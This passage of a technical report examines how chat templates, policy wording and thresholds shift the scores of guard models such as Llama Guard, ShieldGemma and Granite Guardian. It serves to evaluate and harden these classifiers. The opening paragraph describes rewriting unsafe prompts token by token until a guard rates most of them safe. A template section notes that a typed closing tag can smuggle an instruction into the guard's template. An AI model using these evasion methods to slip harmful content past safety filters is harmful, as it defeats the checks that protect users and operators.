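A label-token score takes one run of the model. LLaDA-Guard's default takes six, one for each of three subsets under each of two labels. An ordinary left-to-right model takes two, one per label, and computes its own likelihoods exactly, though these are still only the model's estimates of how people write safe and unsafe text.

The extra computation also lets LLaDA-Guard locate the words behind a high score. The software hides one token at a time and records how far the score falls. *Safety Reconstructed* used this to rewrite unsafe prompts, replacing the tokens that lowered the score most when hidden with ones the model predicted under the label "safe". Qwen3Guard then classified an average of 60.7% of the rewritten prompts as safe, with 99% on XSTest but only 17% on OpenAI Moderation. Choosing the tokens by attention weights instead gave an average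 of 53.0% with LLaDA-Guard's weights and 52.1% with WildGuard's.

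## How the chat template moves the score

A guard model computes its score from both the message and the chat template, so changing the template can change the score even if the message stays the same.

### The parts of a template

The documentation for Meta's *Llama Guard 3* prints that guard's full template. In order, it contains:

1. a start token, which marks the beginning of the input
2. a header that opens a user's turn
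3. an instruction to check the messages of one role, "User" or "Agent", for unsafe content
4. the list of harm categories, between two tags
5. the conversation, between two more tags, with "User:" or "Agent:" before each message
6. an instruction to assess only the last message of the chosen role, and to begin with "safe" or "unsafe"
7. a token that ends the turn, and a header that opens the assistant's turn

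The chat template has two layers of roles. The guard receives the whole request as one user turn, and the conversation under review is quoted inside that turn with its own roles. The guard is expected to give its verdict right after the template's final header.

Meta points out that the tags in steps 4 and 5 are ordinary text, not special tokens. A user could therefore type the closing tag into a message, followed by an instruction, and the guard might treat that instruction as part of the template.

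ShieldGemma uses a quite different template, which tells the model it is a policy expert, puts the message between turn markers, states the policy, and ends by asking whether the message violates it. The template has no assistant header, so the verdict comes directly after the question. The documented template for NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* follows a third design, with an instruction that mentions both user and agent messages even when the caller wants a verdict on a prompt.

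Official versions of the same template don't always match. Meta's documentation gives a template with an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" user or agent, but the worked example adds the word "message", drops a blank line and has a typo in the first sentence. Google tells callers to follow a specific pattern for the best performance, but the printed pattern includes a line of equals signs that Google's sample code leaves out. These differences may hardly matter, but neither company reports how they affect the score.

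Templates also change after release. In *template-format*, pcuenq replaced one line of Meta's published template for Llama Guard 2. An operator whose software downloads the latest template could get different scores from the same model weights, so storing the template with the threshold is sensible.

### Template mistakes that raise no error

If the input stops before the assistant header, the next token due is the header, not the verdict. Both labels then have almost no probability, but renormalizing them still gives a score that looks ordinary. In the Hugging Face library, the "add_generation_prompt" setting adds the header, and the sample code on the page for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* turns it on. The code in the user-written *Tutorial* leaves the setting out and still gets a verdict, so this guard's template apparently includes the header anyway, though another guard's may not.

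The input in the *Tutorial* probably begins with two start tokens. The *Tutorial* turns the conversation into templated text, which already begins with a start token, and then passes it to the tokenizer. Llama 3 tokenizers normally add another. The guard still gave a harmless question about Linux a score of 0.00004, but such a clear case can't show how the extra token affects scores near a threshold. Applying the template and tokenizing in a single call, as the sample code on Meta's page does, avoids the problem, as does telling the tokenizer not to add special tokens.

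**A newline before the verdict.** Meta's template for Llama Guard 3 has a blank line after the user header but ends directly after the assistant header, which probably explains why the guard generates whitespace before its verdict. Meta's documentation shows the output as plain "safe" or "unsafe", and in the model card Meta advises users to take the score from the first token. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this is the wrong position because the first token is whitespace.

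The first-token rule seems to be left over from the original Llama Guard, since ctdfuji quotes nearly the same sentence from that model's card. The rule was presumably right for that version, which Meta gives a different format, with instruction markers instead of headers. The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also stops at the assistant header, so that model probably generates a newline first too. Printing the first few generated tokens shows whether any given version does this.

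A reply in ctdfuji's thread suggests reading the score from the first position of the model's output array instead. If the array comes from a run over the prompt, that position holds the prediction the model makes after reading only the start token, so every message would get the same score.

**A prompt judged as a response.** The conversation given to Llama Guard 3 must omit the agent's response when the guard is judging the user's message, and include both when it is judging the response. If the software tells the guard to judge the last "Agent" message in a conversation that has none, the guard will still write a verdict. In Mozilla.ai's library, Llama Guard judges the full exchange only if the caller supplies a response.

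That library also accepts content unless the generated text contains "unsafe", so a template error that makes the guard generate nonsense would let everything through.

The template that Meta publishes for Llama Guard 3 contains an image token because one version of the guard accepts images. Anyone who copies the template for a text-only version has to delete the token.

The summed probability of the labels will reveal a missing cue or an unexpected newline, but not a doubled start token or the wrong role, because that sum can still be close to 1 with either of those faults. Finding them requires a comparison with a correct template.

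### What a guard scores when there is nothing to judge

A correct template can also bias the score towards one verdict. Liu and colleagues' test, which uses a single space and the word "unsafe" alone, measures this bias in guards from 2024. The table also gives the change in log-odds and the harm scores for an exchange in which both messages are a space.

| Guard | Space as prompt | "unsafe" as prompt | Rise in log-odds | Space as both prompt and response |
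|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 0.818 | 2.6 | 0.269 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 0.165 | 2.9 | 0.008 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.469 | 2.1 | 0.012 |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.706 | 0.905 | 1.4 | 0.706 |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.469 | 0.835 | 1.7 | 0.469 |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 0.080 | 2.9 | 0.223 |

Log-odds are log(score / (1 − score)), which for a renormalized score is the difference between the two logits. On this scale, the word "unsafe" moves WildGuard's score as much as it moves Llama Guard's, and WildGuard's score stays low only because it starts so low.

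The last column comes closest to a pure test of the template, because there is no content in either task. Moving from the prompt task to the response task raises WildGuard's log-odds by 4.0 and lowers Llama Guard 3's by 2.2. An operator who uses one threshold for both tasks is therefore probably applying two standards. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they skipped the newline for Llama Guard 3, so its figures are less certain.

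A lean can decide a borderline case. Llama Guard's score of 0.245 for a space is −1.13 in log-odds. A message that scores 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting the lean gives

−0.41 − (−1.13) = 0.72

which is a score of 0.67, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". This calculation assumes that the template adds the same amount to every message, which a neural network doesn't guarantee.

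This correction, called contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the label gets for an input without content, then renormalizes. For the same message, 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 and 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79. Renormalizing gives 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.79) = 0.67 again.

The correction assumes that an empty input should score 0.50. That makes sense when neither label suits an empty text, but an empty message is harmless, so its harm score should be low. After the correction, a threshold of 0.5 flags every prompt that scores higher than a space, which for WildGuard means every prompt with an original score above 0.005.

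The results fit this explanation. WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, with a rise from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation. The error fell almost to zero on SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, which contain only harmful items, so flagging everything is correct. For the other five guards, the average error on prompts fell by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. On responses, the correction made seven of nine guards worse, including MD-Judge, whose error rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

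When a guard judges a response, the user's prompt can itself bias the score. In the blank-response test by Liu and colleagues, the original Llama Guard had an average harm score of 0.38 after safe prompts and 0.71 after unsafe ones, a difference of 1.39 in log-odds. A shift of that size would raise the score of a borderline response from 0.40 after a safe prompt to 0.73 after an unsafe one.

This is only a rough guide, because the scores of some responses may barely move while others change completely, which an average would not show. For a real response, part of the shift may also be justified. For example, "Yes, go ahead" is harmless after a question about baking but harmful after one about arson.

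### One guard on several interfaces

Many guards now also judge what AI agents do, so their input may be a log of tool calls instead of a chat. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs such records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with policies that vary from case to case. The table gives calibration error in percent.

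| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Every publicly available guard in the test had a calibration error above 30% on at least one benchmark. The smaller Qwen3Guard had an error of only 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, so a guard's good calibration on chat is weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on agent logs.

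These results don't isolate the effect of the template, because the benchmarks also differ in their harms and policies. Qwen3Guard's F1 on ATBench is only 9.8%, which means it missed nearly all the harmful records. A guard trained on chat may be unable to recognize dangerous tool calls, whatever the format.

UniGuard is Qwen3Guard 0.6B with further training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public datasets and wrote each one in up to five forms, as a prompt, a response, a longer conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents. One part of the training loss pulls the model's internal representations of the same case together. Another compares the confidence c in one form's verdict with r, the average probability of the correct label in the case's other forms:

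penalty = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Swapping the two values halves the penalty, because overconfidence is weighted twice as heavily as underconfidence. This term doesn't penalize a confident mistake if the other forms are right, so the ordinary classification loss has to penalize it.

Without the penalty, UniGuard's F1 hardly changes, but its calibration error rises to between 25% and 38%. The effect is clearest when the guard decides only the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a reviewer. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold that let the guard decide at least 80% of development cases. On the three benchmarks, the version without the penalty decided only 34%, 42% and 41% of cases at its threshold, while the full version decided 73%, 78% and 76%. The version without the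 penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it did decide, as expected, because it kept only the easiest ones.

UniGuard gets its score from a small classifier attached to the model's final layer, so an operator can't reproduce its calibration by rewriting the template of an existing generative guard.

### The same meaning in different words

A score can also change when the template is fixed and only the wording of the content changes. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" has a harm score of 0.02, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.59. The second refusal contains the word "unsafe", which by itself raised the scores in the single-word test.

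In a larger test, the language model Qwen 1.5 4B paraphrased responses and then removed the paraphrases that changed the meaning. The table gives the percentage of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

| Guard | Original score 0.75 or higher | In between | 0.25 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
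| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Verdicts on clearly harmless responses almost never changed. Verdicts on clearly harmful ones changed at high rates, which is less alarming if many of the paraphrases didn't keep the meaning, and they may not have. Pinneri and Louizos checked the filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but then it found just 6.5% of the true matches. In one printed example, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the harm score falls from 0.79 to 0.10. The new sentence is milder, so a lower score is reasonable. Round percentages such as 50.0 and 75.0 also suggest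 that few responses were in the first column.

The refusals written and checked by hand are better evidence. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average harm score of 0.02 across many prompts. But after at least one prompt, its score differed by 0.96 from the score of a longer refusal with the same purpose. The score of "I cannot engage in harmful discussions", followed by an offer of other help, never differed by more than 0.03. So the wording of a refusal seems to affect how far the user's prompt can distort its score.

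Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a response roughly the same score. Using the average score as the target pushed the guards towards "safe" and lowered their accuracy. They got better results with a target that depended on how the scores were distributed. For example, when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, they trained the guard towards the scores of the less safe group. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average of the three flip rates fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

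The gains were uneven. On styles absent from training, such as legal or pirate language, the flip rate among clearly harmless responses rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Calibration error fell for the Llama and ShieldGemma guards but rose for both Granite models.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%. The drop comes from how the cases are grouped, since temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. At T = 5, the temperature they fitted for ShieldGemma, a harm score of 0.02 becomes 0.31. Many stable cases therefore move into the middle group and lower its flip rate.

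### A test before deployment

An operator can measure the template's effect by keeping the content fixed:

1. Choose about 200 labelled messages from real traffic, with plenty near the threshold. Add a space, the word "unsafe" and a few harmless refusals to harmful requests.
2. Prepare the official template and several variants, such as the developer's sample code, the template in the software library and versions with small differences in spacing.
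3. Score every message under every template without random sampling. Store the log-odds, the verdict and the summed probability of the labels.
4. For each variant, subtract the official template's log-odds from the variant's, message by message. Look at the average shift and at how much the shifts differ.
5. Count the verdicts that change at the threshold the service will use.

Four invented messages show why the average shift isn't enough.

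| Message | Official template | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Variant B adds 1 to the log-odds of every message. At a threshold of 0.5, this changes the verdict on message 3, but raising the threshold to 0.73 restores all four original verdicts. Variant C's shifts average zero, yet they change two verdicts and rank message 3 above message 2. No threshold can undo this reordering, so the operator would have to choose between the templates by their accuracy on the labelled messages.

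The wording test needs a separate run that keeps the official template fixed and uses several paraphrases of each message. A person should check that the paraphrases preserve the meaning. If the template and the wording changed in the same run, it would be impossible to tell which one changed the verdict. The policy text should stay the same in both tests, because a new definition of harm can change which verdict is correct.

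## How the written policy moves the score

If a new policy forbids something the old one allowed, the correct verdict on some messages changes, and their harm scores should change too. But a score can also move when the correct verdict stays the same, for instance because someone reworded a rule without changing its meaning or put the rules in a different order. Such a wording shift is an error, since the same rule still applies to the same content.

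### One message under three policies

Suppose a user writes, "My ex has blocked me everywhere. How do I find out where she lives now?" The table gives invented scores from one guard.

| Policy | Violation? | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with locating a person who has cut off contact | yes | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| No threats and no instructions for physical violence | no | 0.15 | −1.73 |
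| No assistance to users who want to trace someone who has ended contact with them | yes | 0.46 | −0.16 |

The violence policy allows the question, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.15 is correct. The last policy forbids the same thing as the first, so the fall to 0.46 comes from the change in wording. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.46 lets the message through.

It is often hard to tell whether two texts state the same rule, so the operator can ask annotators to label the message under both. If 16 out of 20 call it a violation under the first wording and 15 out of 20 under the last, the guard's score of 0.46 for the last wording is too low. If only 9 out of 20 do so under the last wording, that score is about right, and whoever reworded the policy accidentally changed the rule.

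A score can also fail to change when it should. If a guard gave this message 0.80 under the violence policy, the score would reflect how suspicious the message looks, regardless of the policy.

### How three guards take in a policy

Llama Guard takes its whole list of categories in one call and gives one score for all of them. An operator can add, delete or rewrite categories, and each description can include what the category forbids and what it allows. During training, Inan and colleagues removed random categories that an example didn't violate and shuffled the category numbers, so that the model couldn't memorize a fixed list.

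Each ShieldGemma call includes one of four principles, worded differently for prompts and responses. The prompt version covers text that contains or requests harmful content, while the response version covers only harmful content the chatbot generates.

Google publishes two versions of ShieldGemma's hate speech principle for checking user prompts. The version in the sample prompt is a single sentence about hate based on race, gender and six other attributes. The version in the table of guidelines is much longer, adds age and veteran status, and explicitly allows positive references to protected groups. An insult aimed at veterans clearly breaks the long version but arguably not the short one. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how the user describes the principles, but doesn't report how much the wording changes the scores.

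Granite Guardian also takes one risk definition per call, placed between two special tokens. An operator can choose an umbrella definition, "harm", or a narrower one such as violence or profanity. Some narrow definitions exclude content that others cover. The profanity definition leaves out slurs against groups, for example, and the unethical behavior definition leaves out physical violence. A low score under one definition therefore doesn't mean the message is harmless.

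The length of the policy may also matter. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens based on early testing, and reports small losses of accuracy when a prompt contains several policies.

### Evidence that scores follow the policy

Llama Guard's category tests are the best evidence in this report that a guard can apply the policy it is given. Inan and colleagues put a single category in the policy and counted every message that didn't violate it as a negative, even if the message violated another category. To do well, the guard had to give a low score to a request for drugs when the policy mentioned only weapons.

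The full set of labelled prompts includes 6,769 harmful ones, of which only 166 are about illegal weapons. A guard that separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly but ignored the policy would rank the weapons prompts randomly among the harmful ones. Its area under the precision-recall curve would be about 166/6,769 = 0.025, whereas Llama Guard's was 0.798. For sexual content, the same calculation gives 0.04 for a guard that ignores the policy, compared with 0.692 for Llama Guard.

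However, these categories come from the guard's own training. To test an unfamiliar policy, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI Moderation, a benchmark of 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's categories, and changed only the part of the prompt before each text.

| Policy text given to Llama Guard | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Its own categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories, briefly described | 0.847 |
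| OpenAI's categories, with 2 to 4 examples each | 0.872 |

The labels are the same in all three rows, so a policy text that matches them better should improve the ranking, and it does. But replacing the whole list of categories added only 0.01. Either the two lists forbid mostly the same texts, or the guard relies partly on a general idea of harm learned in training. The examples helped more, perhaps because they included safe texts that came close to violating the policy.

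The area depends only on the ranking, so it can't show whether the new policy also moved texts across a given threshold.

General-purpose models can be worse at keeping policies apart. The *ShieldGemma* paper tested GPT-4 with the same kind of prompt, one principle at a time, and GPT-4 classified 76% of the hate speech items as harassment. By the human raters' labels, at most 16% of the 895 hate speech items could also have been harassment, because only 141 items in the test set were labeled with more than one type of harm.

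Padhi and colleagues note that custom definitions for Granite Guardian "require testing". When they narrowed the definition of harm to jailbreaking, the guard caught every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat. But they give no false-positive rate for that run, and a guard that flagged everything would have the same recall.

### Combining the scores of several policies

When a guard checks one policy per call, the operator has to combine several scores into one decision. The usual rule is to take the highest score, as Inan and colleagues did for commercial moderation services that return a score for each category. Under this rule, each added policy gives a harmless message another chance to be flagged. The earlier figure of 12% for six policies is the worst case, and the table compares it with policies whose false positives overlap.

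| Overlap between false positives | Overall rate if each policy flags 2% | Rate per policy that keeps the overall rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 0.17% |
| Independent | 11.4% | 0.17% |
| Complete | 2.0% | 1.00% |

The overlap is unknown until someone measures it, so it is easier to set one threshold on the highest score. With 1,000 harmless messages, the operator records each message's highest score and chooses a threshold that at most 10 of those scores exceed. Setting six separate thresholds, each exceeded by 0.17% of harmless messages, would be much less reliable because each would depend on one or two messages.

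If all six policies share one threshold, harmless messages that score high under the profanity policy can use up most of the 1% false-positive allowance and force the threshold up for the other five. An operator can then give profanity its own, higher threshold and check the false-positive rate across all six policies.

The highest score is also not the probability that the message breaks at least one policy. That probability can't be lower than the highest score, and it can't be higher than the sum of the scores or 1, whichever is smaller. To get a single number, some software might multiply the chances that each policy is intact:

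p(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

This formula is correct only if the violations are independent, given the message. Suppose a message scores 0.60 for hate speech and 0.50 for harassment. The formula gives 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. But if both scores depend on the same ambiguous phrase, and the message is harassment only if it is hate speech, the right answer is 0.60. If the two violations can't occur together, the scores can't both be right, since they add up to more than 1.

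GPT-4's 76% suggests that dependence is common, because words that are harmful under one policy can raise the score under another. Multiplying counts those words as new evidence each time. It also adds up small errors, so a harmless message that scores 0.10 under each of six policies gets a combined score of 1 − 0.90⁶ = 0.47, while its highest score is 0.10.

Putting all the policies in one prompt avoids the choice, since the guard then gives one overall score. It also needs only one call. But the operator can't set a separate threshold for each policy, and a guard trained on single policies may handle a combined one badly.

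### Two results for ShieldGemma on one benchmark

A guard model's F1 can depend heavily on the policy and the threshold. In 2024, Padhi and colleagues compared Granite Guardian with other guards and reported an F1 of 0.234 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on OpenAI Moderation. Google reported 0.821 for the same model on the same benchmark, but the two tests differed in almost every setting.

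| | Padhi and colleagues | *ShieldGemma* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "Dangerous Content" only | OpenAI's own definition of each category |
| Overall score | score under that policy | highest score over the categories |
| Text presented as | user's prompt | chatbot's response to an empty prompt |
| Threshold | 0.5 | the one with the highest F1 |
| F1 | 0.234 | 0.821 |
| Measure without a threshold | ROC area 0.721 | precision-recall area 0.907 |

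The benchmark's 522 harmful texts include sexual content, hate and harassment. The "Dangerous Content" principle covers harm to oneself or others, such as building weapons, promoting terrorism or giving instructions for suicide. A racial insult doesn't violate this principle, so "No" is the correct answer under the policy but counts as a miss under the benchmark's labels.

An F1 of 0.234 means the guard caught very few of the harmful texts. Its recall was 13% if everything it flagged was harmful, and 15% if only half was. Across all of Padhi and colleagues' test sets combined, its precision was 0.886 and its recall 0.262. Either a policy that is too narrow or a threshold that is too high would produce this pattern.

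The area under the ROC curve helps to separate the two, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve normally bends one way, getting flatter as the threshold falls. If such a curve passes through a point with recall t and false-positive rate f, it lies on or above the two straight lines that join this point to the corners, so

area ≥ (1 + t − f) / 2

An area of 0.721 therefore limits t − f to 0.442. With 522 harmful and 1,158 harmless texts,

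F1 = 2 × 522t / (522 + 522t + 1,158f)

and the highest value this can reach within the limit is about 0.62. A better threshold could have raised the F1 from 0.234 to 0.62 at most, which leaves a gap of at least 0.20 to Google's figure. (A curve of a stranger shape could allow 0.821, but only if about 70% of the harmful texts were at the very top of the ranking and the rest were below most of the harmless ones.)

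The policy is the most likely cause of the remaining gap, but the text's role also differed, and the scoring formula may have too. Padhi and colleagues say they adapted each rival guard to produce a probability, but they don't give the formula for ShieldGemma.

On ToxicChat, by contrast, the threshold alone could explain the whole gap in F1. Padhi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.181 and a ROC area of 0.851, while Google's optimal F1 is 0.694. By the same calculation, that ROC area allows an F1 of up to 0.82. However, the two tests may not have used the same messages, since Padhi and colleagues kept only those with human annotations and also counted jailbreak attempts as harmful.

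An operator can't judge from either figure how well ShieldGemma would work in practice. Padhi and colleagues gave Granite Guardian its umbrella definition but ShieldGemma only one of its four principles, although they describe the setup as a direct comparison. They ran Llama Guard with its full default list, and the original Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.755 on OpenAI Moderation. Google's 0.821 is too optimistic because it uses the threshold that turned out best on the test labels, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the labels of new traffic.

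The 0.821 is still useful evidence about custom policies. The ShieldGemma team gave the model OpenAI's definitions, which differ from the ones it was trained on, and the model ranked the texts well under them.

Anyone with the model could settle the question by scoring the 1,680 texts under both policy setups and computing F1 for each setup at 0.5 and at its best threshold. Scoring the texts a third time, with the OpenAI definitions but with the texts presented as prompts, would show whether the role mattered.

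### Asking the model to be 90% certain

An operator who wants fewer false positives might write the threshold into the prompt. Chegini and colleagues tested this by telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least X% certain, with X between 60 and 99. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, setting X to 90 raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

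This result is surprising because an instruction that only moved the threshold would not have changed recall at 1% false positives. A model that followed the instruction exactly would output "unsafe" only when its original score was above 0.90. That is the same as subtracting log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 from the log-odds of every message and keeping the threshold at 0.5. A score of 0.95 would become 0.68, and a score of 0.80 would become 0.31.

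The order of the messages wouldn't change. The evaluator chooses a new threshold for the new scores to measure recall at 1% false positives, so the same messages would be above it. The instruction must therefore have changed the ranking.

One plausible explanation is that the instruction changed the reasoning traces. Without it, a trace about a doubtful message may end in "unsafe", with a score close to 1. With it, the trace may end with the conclusion that the case isn't certain enough, which gives a score close to 0. Chegini and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning gives the model more context for applying the requirement. This would also explain why the instruction had little effect on scores without reasoning.

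A few messages can produce a large effect. The version of ToxicChat that Padhi and colleagues used has 362 harmful and 2,491 harmless messages, and Chegini and colleagues' recall figures fit the same counts. At most 24 harmless messages can then be above the threshold, and the gain is about 67 more harmful messages caught. If the instruction lowered the scores of a few dozen top-scoring harmless messages, the threshold could drop far enough to catch those additional harmful ones.

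The starting point of 21.5% is uncertain. For the same model with reasoning on the same benchmark, the paper also reports 19.3% in its main results and 25.8% with a prompt that asks for a confidence rating. The gain of 18.6 points is nearly three times this 6.5-point range, so it is probably real, although 90% was one of several levels tested.

Whether the instruction makes reasoning worthwhile depends on the model. With the instruction, QwQ-32B reaches 40.1%, still below the 49.7% its direct score reached in the main experiments. K2-Think reaches 55.0%, above the 49.4% for its direct score, though these figures come from different runs.

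The percentage in the prompt has no guaranteed meaning. If a model applied a 90% standard, at least 90% of the messages it flagged would be harmful, but Chegini and colleagues don't report whether this was the case. FlexGuard's strictness settings have a predictable effect on decisions because they move a threshold along a fixed scale. A certainty instruction doesn't change which verdicts are correct, so it affects the scores only through its wording. That happened to improve the ranking on this benchmark, but it could worsen the ranking on another model or policy.

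### Why a new policy needs a new threshold check

A threshold tuned under one policy could fail under another, even if the guard gave every message the same score under both, because different messages would count as harmless. Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled messages, of which 400 violate a broad policy. The threshold flags 300 of those and 96 of the other 9,600, a false-positive rate of 1%.

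The operator then drops the rule against profanity, which makes 150 of the 400 violations acceptable. If 120 of the 150 are above the threshold and the guard's scores stay the same, those 120 become false positives.

| | Broad policy | Profanity allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 300 of 400 (75%) | 180 of 250 (72%) |
| Harmless messages flagged | 96 of 9,600 (1.0%) | 216 of 9,750 (2.2%) |

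The false-positive rate has more than doubled even though the scores haven't changed. A guard that followed the new policy perfectly would score the 120 messages below the threshold, and a real guard will probably do so for some of them.

Rewording the policy can add to the problem, as changing the template can. If the new text also adds 1 to the log-odds of every message, a threshold of 0.80 will flag every message that used to score above about 0.60.

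The check doesn't require a new dataset. Annotators relabel only the messages that the changed rule could affect, and the guard scores the whole set under both policy texts. If scores change on messages whose labels stayed the same, the new wording has shifted the scores. Scores on messages whose labels changed show whether the guard applies the new rule. If it doesn't, no threshold can fix the problem, but the operator can reword the rule or add borderline examples, as Inan and colleagues did, and score the set again.

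The operator should choose the new threshold last, on messages that were not used to choose the wording. Later edits to the policy need the same check, even if they look harmless. In one of the judge tests described earlier, moving an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy reversed a verdict that had been the same in four runs.
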